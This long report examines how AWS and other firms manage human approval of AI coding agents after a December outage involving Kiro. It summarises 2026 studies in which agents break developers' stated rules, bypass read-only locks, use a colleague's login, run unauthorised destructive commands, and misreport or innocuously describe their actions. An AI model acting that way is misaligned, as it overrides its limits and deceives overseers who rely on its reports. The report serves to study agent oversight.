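AWS allows an action only if the agent's role, its maximum set of permissions and the task policy all permit it. Suppose someone mistakenly gives an agent's role permission to read, update, restart and delete. The agent's maximum set allows reading, updating and restarting, and the policy for its current task, finding out why a dashboard is slow, allows reading and restarting. The agent can then only read and restart, so the mistake in the role does no harm.

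If each layer had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly allowing deletion, and the errors were independent, all three would allow it about once in 8,000 cases. But the errors may not be independent, because an engineer who wrongly believes that an account contains only test systems could make the same mistake in all three layers.

The task policy is the layer most likely to have prevented the December outage, but its effect is also the hardest to judge. If the engineers asked Kiro to diagnose a fault, a narrow policy would have excluded deletion. If they told it to fix the problem however it could, as the phrase "without intervention" suggests, a system that generates permissions from the user's intent might have granted broad ones. AWS recommends temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, which would have limited how long Kiro could act, but a delete command takes only seconds to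 send.

All these layers depend on someone knowing what they actually permit, and the lack of that knowledge was the problem in December. Amazon has since worked on this. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that Steve Schmidt, the company's chief security officer, described a system called Greenlight in December 2026. Greenlight examines agents' access controls using automated reasoning, which derives by logic what a set of rules allows. Before assigning a supposedly narrow role to an agent, an engineer could use such a check to find out that the role can delete a live service.

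### Where Amazon still wants a person to approve

Amazon still supports human approval for some agent actions, and AWS explained which ones more clearly in its advice to NIST than Brandwine did in the interview. AWS wants a person to make the final decision before an agent modifies valuable production data, moves money or sends sensitive information outside the company. It tells companies to "resist the temptation" to require human approval for routine, low-risk actions. AWS says too many requests make approval "reflexive rather than deliberate" and shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail".

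AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* turns this into a procedure that uses fixed rules, not a language model, to rate the risk of each action. An agent may read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and actions such as deleting data need stricter approval, perhaps from several people. Reviewers should see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action.

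Under these rules, Kiro's deletion belongs in the strictest category, so it should have required a person's approval even by the standard that Amazon's security staff favoured in 2026.

AWS's own Kiro doesn't fully follow the guidance. AWS tells customers never to let a reviewer approve every future action of some type, because this open-ended trust would "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations". Kiro lets users do almost exactly this, with the lone asterisk in the editor or the option to trust every command in the terminal.

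AWS also expects companies to give agents more freedom over time. A company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. Once the record is good enough, the company reviews the agent's actions afterward instead of approving them in advance. But a bored reviewer agrees with everything, so agreement rises as the reviewer's attention falls, and the company may take the higher agreement as proof that the agent no longer needs supervision.

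The record of what happened is a better guide, but it takes a long time to collect. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one recommendation in a thousand is dangerous, a company would need to see about 3,000 safe ones in a row. A reviewer who sees 20 a day would take 150 working days to get there. The result would also apply only to the kind of work the agent had been doing, so AWS's advice to extend autonomy one type of operation at a time is sensible.

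### Peer review and "every mutating step"

Amazon's February remedy fits this scheme if peers review who gets access to live systems, because those decisions are infrequent and important. If peers must approve every command, they have the kind of job that Brandwine says people quickly start doing badly. The Stack, a technology news site, noted at the time that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covered access for an agent.

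Another Amazon manager, Steve Tarcza, had described a much stricter rule in April. Tarcza leads StoreGen, which builds AI tools for the developers of Amazon's shops. Wondrasek (2026), in *Amazon's Internal Probe*, quotes him as saying at the AWS London Summit that a human must approve "every mutating step that an AI might do", meaning every step that changes something. The rule covered even publishing a document for someone to read.

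The remark comes from an interview by Tim Anderson in The Register. The news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces the article's subheading, which includes the phrase "human-review everything", so Wondrasek probably hasn't distorted Tarcza's position.

Tarcza's conference talk from December 2025, about two weeks before the outage, has a different emphasis. In an automatic transcript published by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, he says that Amazon's small development teams have "full end-to-end ownership" of their software, including its quality, stability and operation. This sounds much like Brandwine's idea of accountability.

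Taken literally, the April rule conflicts with AWS's advice to NIST, which opposes having a person approve every routine, low-risk action. A document for colleagues to read is about as routine and low-risk as a change can be. AWS's more detailed procedure is closer to Tarcza's position, because a reviewer must approve even low-risk changes. A separate AWS guide lets medium-risk actions go ahead as long as the operator knows about them. The company doesn't seem to have settled where routine approval should stop.

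The two men also work on different things. Wondrasek reports that Tarcza's team deploys software with conventional systems, which behave predictably, rather than with AI. The team's agents mostly produce things that a person can read before they take effect. Brandwine was talking about agents that act on live systems, perhaps hundreds of times a day. A rule that every change needs approval is much easier to follow for Tarcza's team.

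Approving each step may get harder as teams speed up. Amazon had asked StoreGen to make developers three times faster, and pilot teams delivered features four times as fast as before, according to Kazuya's summary of the talk. If each feature still involves as many steps, those teams have four times as many approvals to give. McLaren Stanley, an Amazon engineer whose team generates all its code with agents, said in Brandsit's *A programmer without a keyboard?* that there was a lot of human review "at the very beginning", which suggests that his team has since cut back. He also said other teams were at various stages, so Tarcza's rule probably doesn't describe Amazon as a whole.

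### Following the magenta line

Security engineers outside Amazon were having the same argument. On 2 June, 18 days before Brandwine's interview, Brandon Sherman of the software company Temporal Technologies gave a talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec. The abstract for *Artificial Intelligence 🤝 Natural Stupidity* (Sherman, 2026) uses the AWS outage as its main example of an agent's script going wrong. Sherman considers a human in the loop "not inherently a bad solution", but a risky one, because even very clever people do stupid things.

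Sherman takes his warning from aviation. The phrase "Children of the Magenta Line" comes from a 1997 American Airlines training session and describes pilots who depend too much on the programmed route, which navigation screens show as a magenta line. In 1995, the crew of the airline's Flight 965 followed that line into a mountain in Colombia. The pilots had selected a radio beacon by its initial, and the flight computer chose a different beacon with the same initial. Colombian investigators found that one pilot had made the change without first getting the other's approval, which the airline's procedures required.

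That detail makes the crash more like the December outage than Sherman's abstract suggests, since the AWS engineers reportedly also went ahead without a second person's approval. The comparison to a crew obediently following a screen fits less well, because it isn't known whether anyone at Amazon was watching Kiro's plan.

Sherman partly agrees with Amazon. He argues that AI hasn't changed the threats a company faces, since people could always write scripts that did terrible damage faster than anyone could by clicking. He also says that deleting production isn't actually a bad thing, presumably meaning that a well-designed service should survive it. His counterexample is Code Spaces, a code-hosting company that closed in 2014 after an intruder deleted most of its data and backups.

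If that is his point, it exposes a gap in Amazon's alternative. Separate identities, bans and permission limits are all meant to prevent the deletion, and none would have shortened the outage. If Amazon could have rebuilt Cost Explorer in ten minutes, few people would have heard of the outage. Conference Intel's *Artificial Intelligence 🤝 Natural Stupidity* (2026), a summary of the talk, describes its main recommendation as designing systems that prevent errors instead of relying on people's vigilance. Regular practice at rebuilding would serve the same purpose, though it would cost money.

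### Who gains from fewer approvals

An obvious objection is that Amazon makes money from agents, and approval slows them down. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* notes that AWS sells agents that can recruit, code and process claims. A customer who must pay someone to approve every step has less reason to buy one. Amazon also sells an alternative to approving every step. In its advice to NIST, AWS recommends its own product, Bedrock AgentCore, for agent identities and policies. In November, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, urged companies to be bold in deploying AI and argued that safety can't rely on an "emergency brake", according to Moore (2026), in *'Get the foundation right'*.

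Brandwine said Amazon was weighing the risk of "untried, untested software" against the risk of falling behind and failing to deliver for its customers.

His argument deserves checking because of the commercial motive, but it holds up reasonably well. Dickerson, who had no agents to sell, had made much the same case in March. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat security conference in August called for distinct agent identities, task-specific permissions and human oversight of high-risk actions, which is close to AWS's published position. But Sarginson's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* (2026) was still arguing in late November that agents need verifiable authorisation from a person. That is compatible with AWS's advice for dangerous actions, but harder to reconcile with letting agents handle other actions alone.

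A more serious objection is that accountability comes after the harm. Brandwine pointed out that agents, unlike people, don't fear losing their jobs or going to jail. Amazon's system therefore relies on the fear, or at least the conscience, of a person who may not see an agent's action until it is over. AWS acknowledges that an agent can do something unintended "at machine speed, before a human can intervene".

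Accountability can still prevent some harm by making people more careful when they set up an agent. This works for foreseeable risks, such as giving an agent a role nobody has checked. It works less well when engineers wrongly believe their role is narrow, as Amazon says they did in December, because they see little reason to check it. In that case, AWS's complaint that rubber-stamp approval leaves people "in a position to fail" also applies to the accountable owner, who must answer for an action they had no chance to refuse.

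## May to December 2026: what records of coding-agent use show about human checks

Most people who argued over the Kiro outage reasoned from one or a few accidents. Three 2026 research papers use far more material: logs of real coding sessions, public bug reports, and simulated continuations of real sessions. In August, Anthropic also released figures on how people answer approval prompts in Claude Code. None of this evidence comes from Kiro, but the people in it were supervising very similar software.

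### How often agents break the rules they are given

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 20,574 coding-agent sessions that developers had made public, from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find points where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and then to discard those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged about 93 per cent to be genuine.

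In 38 per cent of the episodes, the agent had broken a constraint that the developer had stated. That is about 6,200 violations, or three for every ten sessions, though some sessions probably had several, so the share of sessions affected was probably lower. Many of the constraints had little to do with safety. One developer wanted a small database change that let a single column stay empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to. In more serious cases, agents ran destructive commands without authorisation, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put users' data at risk.

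Developers objected less often per message as time went on. Broken constraints made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, but because the total was shrinking, the number of violations did not necessarily rise. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following the developer's instructions.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested what agents do when something blocks them. They took 100 real sessions from one of the collections that Tang and colleagues had used, cut each one partway through, and had an AI simulate both the user and the computer from that point on. They ran three recent models as the agent in three scenarios, for 900 runs in all. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file and got an error because the file was read-only.

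The models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, often by changing the file's permissions. Many engineers would do the same, because a read-only file is often a nuisance. So Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock under this rule, but Kimi K3 did in 13 sessions. In one of those sessions, its reasoning acknowledged the rule and included the sentence "I need to work around it."

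The drop fits Brandwine's experience that agents behave better when someone explains a restriction. Still, zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would be high for an agent that runs into locked files many times a day.

An agent with ordinary access to a computer can often remove a lock on a file, but it can't widen its own AWS role unless the role allows that. It can, however, get past a narrow role by using someone else's login. In another scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. In some runs the agent never found the login, so the rate among agents that find one is probably higher. In the remaining scenario, the user only asked questions, but the models edited files in 6 to 31 sessions, though some of those edits changed only comments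 or documentation.

Because Lim and Neo designed the scenarios to tempt the models, their percentages are not rates for ordinary use. The same DeepSeek model played the user and judged the results, which could have skewed the figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The simulation seems to have been realistic. A judge model rated the continuations about as convincing as the original sessions, and only five of the 900 runs contained any suggestion from the agent that it might be in a test.

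### Who notices

Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if a developer objected to it, so their data exclude mistakes that nobody caught and most of those that an agent caught before anyone complained. This affects their finding that, among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91 per cent and corrected itself in 3 per cent.

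The study therefore can't measure how much people miss. It is evidence that human checks can be useful, since developers working with an agent turn by turn caught thousands of errors. But those developers were checking their own work in progress and knew what they wanted. A colleague approving someone else's production change has less information to judge it by.

That colleague may depend on the agent's own account of its work, but in 23 per cent of the episodes the agent had misreported what it had done, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded. An agent can also describe a bad action in harmless terms. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, GPT-5.6 Terra found that someone had marked a file as unchangeable, correctly identified this as deliberate protection, and removed the protection. It described each step as a routine repair of the file's permissions, which anyone skimming the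 log could easily have believed.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examined more serious failures. Yan searched the public issue trackers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, used a script to rank 1,161 reports, and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail. Nobody reported noticing a problem before the agent's action began. In nine episodes the person noticed during the action, in five afterwards but before it had further effects, and in 16 only once it had done damage.

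Yan's selection criteria nearly guarantee the result of zero out of 30, so it is weak evidence against approval prompts. Yan included an episode only if the agent had apparently crossed a boundary or if a means of stopping it or recovering from its actions had failed. A developer who saw the word "delete" in a prompt and refused would have no such incident to report.

A person who notices a problem in time may still not be able to stop the damage. People's interventions contained the problem fully in six episodes, partly in eight and not at all in another eight. In the rest, people didn't try or the report is unclear. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would also wipe out unsaved work.

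### How much damage people can undo

Tang and colleagues found that 90.5 per cent of the problem episodes in the session logs only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4 per cent did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07 per cent, did damage that was hard to reverse.

The count of eleven is unreliable because a language model assigned the severity labels, and it matched the experts' labels only 64 per cent of the time in a sample of 100. With so few serious cases, a handful of wrong labels would change the total considerably. The logs also leave out companies' private projects, where an agent might have access to much more valuable systems.

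Taken at face value, the figure means one hard-to-reverse episode in about 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a company whose engineers run 10,000 sessions a week would have about five such episodes a week. An individual developer could therefore reasonably feel that agents are safe even though their employer regularly has accidents.

In most of the 11 cases, the agent went beyond its explicit authorisation. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't saved to it. Five of the 11 cases affected something outside the project, compared with about 3 per cent of the easily reversed cases. Such damage was more common when developers used agents in the terminal, where agents more often deploy software and call outside services.

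The outcomes in Yan's sample are worse, as one would expect from a collection of well-documented accidents. Three of the 30 episodes ended in critical or irreversible damage, and 12 in material damage on the user's own machine. In one case, an agent tried to move folders, found that the destination wasn't empty, and deleted the originals. The user lost five project directories that had no backup.

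Neither study has a good category for the December outage, in which the deletion was reversible but the recovery was slow.

### What people thought their settings did

Yan also asked what each person relied on when letting the agent act. In 17 of the 30 episodes, a control existed and worked as designed, but the person couldn't see what it covered. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there. But the rules loaded only if the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent used terminal commands instead, and a corrupted file got into the backups before anyone noticed.

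In only three episodes, a control failed even though the person had understood it correctly. In one, a Gemini CLI user had set 14 rules to block dangerous commands, including branch deletion (branches are separate lines of development in a project). The program listed all the rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. In five other episodes, the person had assumed that software enforced a written instruction, and in the remaining five, they hadn't known that the agent could take a certain action.

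Settings also failed by being too restrictive. Some users of Codex's desktop version gave the agent full access and set it never to ask for approval, but it still refused deletions they had clearly authorised because a hidden setting overrode the visible one.

The engineer's mistaken belief about the role in December, as Amazon describes it, resembles the cases in Yan's largest group. Yan recommends that people handing over a task be shown which actions a permission covers and which part of the software enforces it. In December, a line stating that the agent could delete live environments might have been enough.

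The 17-to-3 split is less reliable than it looks. Yan did all the classification alone, with an AI assistant proposing categories, and never carried out a planned consistency check. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, if a safety rule silently fails to load, many users would call that a broken control, whatever its designers intended.

### What people do with approval prompts

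Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reported that users were accepting 93 per cent of prompts, and argued that human review wasn't working as designed. By August 2026 the acceptance rate had reached 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

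A high approval rate, like the code reviews that Amazon's developers shipped unchanged, doesn't show whether people were careless. To judge that, someone has to know which commands were dangerous.

Anthropic ran a test of that kind, and the software company Hyrax describes the results on its blog. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 per cent. In that mode, a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and risky) decides in place of the user.

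The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Brandwine and Dickerson described this decline, but even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, which doesn't fit Brandwine's claim that people do a good job at first. Fatigue made the testers worse, but most of the failure must have another cause. Perhaps they didn't recognise the commands as dangerous, or assumed that the agent was acting correctly. If so, giving reviewers fewer prompts won't help much unless the prompts also explain the danger.

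A person working alongside the classifier might not add much either. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and if people caught 13.6 per cent of those as well, they would stop about 16 more. They could do better if they saw only the doubtful cases and had time to think about them.

Anthropic wants customers to leave its agent running for hours, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. It also says that teams using auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which would leave their colleagues with more code to review. The comparison covers operators approving their own agents' commands, so it is relevant to the prompt that Kiro may or may not have shown in December, but much less to the second person Amazon now requires.

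Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, 13 times the rate at which they reject individual permission prompts. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and many rejections may be requests for a different design rather than objections to something dangerous. Still, a step such as deleting and rebuilding the billing environment is easier to judge in a plan than as one of a long series of commands.

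Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August, but companies on its enterprise plan still have to switch it on. Some users still make a few decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review himself, because that work affects other teams.

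### Where people at Amazon still decide

Amazon gave its agents more unattended work over the same months. In August it announced Kiro Crew, an open-source system for running several Kiro agents at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) reports that incident investigations, migrations and other jobs can continue "without active supervision". Developers still choose and assign the jobs, but that protects them less in a migration, which changes things as it runs, than in an investigation, which can end in a report for someone to read.

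The team that runs the servers behind Kiro has described one such arrangement in detail. Its agent investigates alarms, and *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) gives an example from a Sunday night. An alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. because a model's answers were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step, with each claim linked to the query behind it. The engineer on call read this and decided what to do.

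Only 3.1 per cent of this agent's tool calls do anything other than read. Its sessions start with read-only access to AWS accounts, and a request for administrator access returns an error. Only people can close a ticket or change its severity, and any fix the agent drafts must pass human review.

In December, Kiro reportedly diagnosed the fault and applied its own fix. The triage agent could reach the same bad conclusion, but it could only recommend the deletion. A tired engineer might still have to judge a confidently worded report at 2:46 in the morning, and the March wiki incident showed that a person can follow bad advice from an AI tool. Linking to the evidence helps if the engineer opens the links. The system that saves engineers' corrections for later sessions also once accepted whatever text was pending, so a mistake could have spread much as it did from the outdated wiki.

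AWS Emulator, which Amazon released on 11 November, had much less human review. It imitates more than 200 AWS services on a developer's own computer, so agents can test software without using the real cloud. Goldberg (2026) writes in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that agents produced all of the emulator and that his team "hasn't written or reviewed any of the code".

People decided how the agents would work and built the limits around them. An agent first writes a test of how an AWS service behaves and corrects the test until it passes against the real service. Agents then work on the emulator until it passes the same test. Sivasubramanian (2026), in *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code*, gives the example of a message queue. After one program receives a message, the queue should hide that message from other programs for a set time, and the emulator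 has to do the same.

Few projects have such an exact standard to test against, because a team building something new has no finished version to copy. A bug in the emulator is also more likely to spoil someone's test than to take down a live service. Amazon dropped code review in about the safest place it could, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if it did the same for Cost Explorer.

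The emulator might have let Kiro test its December repair beforehand. But it has documented limits around regions and IAM, AWS's permissions system, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026). A test could have shown that the plan would take the service down without showing that the engineer's role allowed this in the live account.

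AWS is adding other automatic checks. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Project C2, which tries to prove mathematically that code will behave as intended in every situation. When a proof fails, C2 writes a test to confirm the bug and suggests a fix, which developers then implement. In a data store used by payment systems, it found a bug that could have charged customers twice, the same fault as in Ginac's invented example. But C2 checks code, and correct code wouldn't have kept anyone from deleting the environment it ran in.

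Kathy Kam, the Kiro team's head of engineering, says in an interview that each of its engineers may have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). If all 50 asked for approval once every ten minutes, the engineer would get a request every 12 seconds. Kam's engineers plan and divide the work beforehand so that agents can run with little interruption. She gives more scrutiny to decisions that are hard to undo, which Amazon calls one-way doors. Her example is how Kiro stores its memory of past work, because customers will come to rely on it. An optional add-on gets less scrutiny.

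People seem to be more involved at Google DeepMind than in the AWS Emulator project. Decrypt reported in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of the lab's production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Goldberg wrote the emulator agents' first instructions and his team built their limits, which could count as steering. DeepMind's figure also covers a whole organisation, while the emulator is one unusually suitable project. The 88 per cent isn't a rate of human review either, since a person who steers a change at the start has not necessarily checked it at the end.

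### Free reading, gated writing

The triage agent may read freely but change very little without permission, and people make the few decisions that matter most. AWS has published a more formal version of this design, in which every new agent may only read and list things, however well it did in testing. An agent that scores high enough moves up a tier and may also make changes if a person approves.

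The design requires much less human attention. At the triage team's rate, about six calls in a 200-call investigation would do more than read. Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after 50 prompts, a point that an engineer asked to approve all 200 calls would soon pass. An engineer asked to approve only six would have time to check what each one would do.

Separating reading from writing suits investigation better than programming, because an agent that writes code has to change files all day. Most of those changes are easy to undo, so Kam's distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions is probably a better guide for programming. Reading isn't entirely safe either, because an agent that can read anything may find a colleague's login, as in Lim and Neo's test. Companies therefore need to keep passwords and similar secrets where the agent can't read them.

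AWS's scoring system rates an agent on only its last 50 actions, but it would take about 3,000 to rule out a rate of one dangerous action in a thousand with reasonable confidence. The system could therefore promote agents that a company shouldn't trust with a live service.

No published study has yet made a controlled comparison of outage rates under this design and older ones, or with and without human approval. The studies by Tang, Yan, and Lim and Neo counted objections, accident reports and simulated choices, and Anthropic's test counted blocked commands. Any of these measures could improve without outages becoming rarer.

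If one production change in 5,000 caused an outage and the new design halved that rate, a proper comparison would need about 235,000 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. He and colleagues studied fewer pull requests than one such group would need. Amazon is one of the few companies that could collect enough changes in a reasonable time. It could assign teams at random to one design or the other and count the outages.
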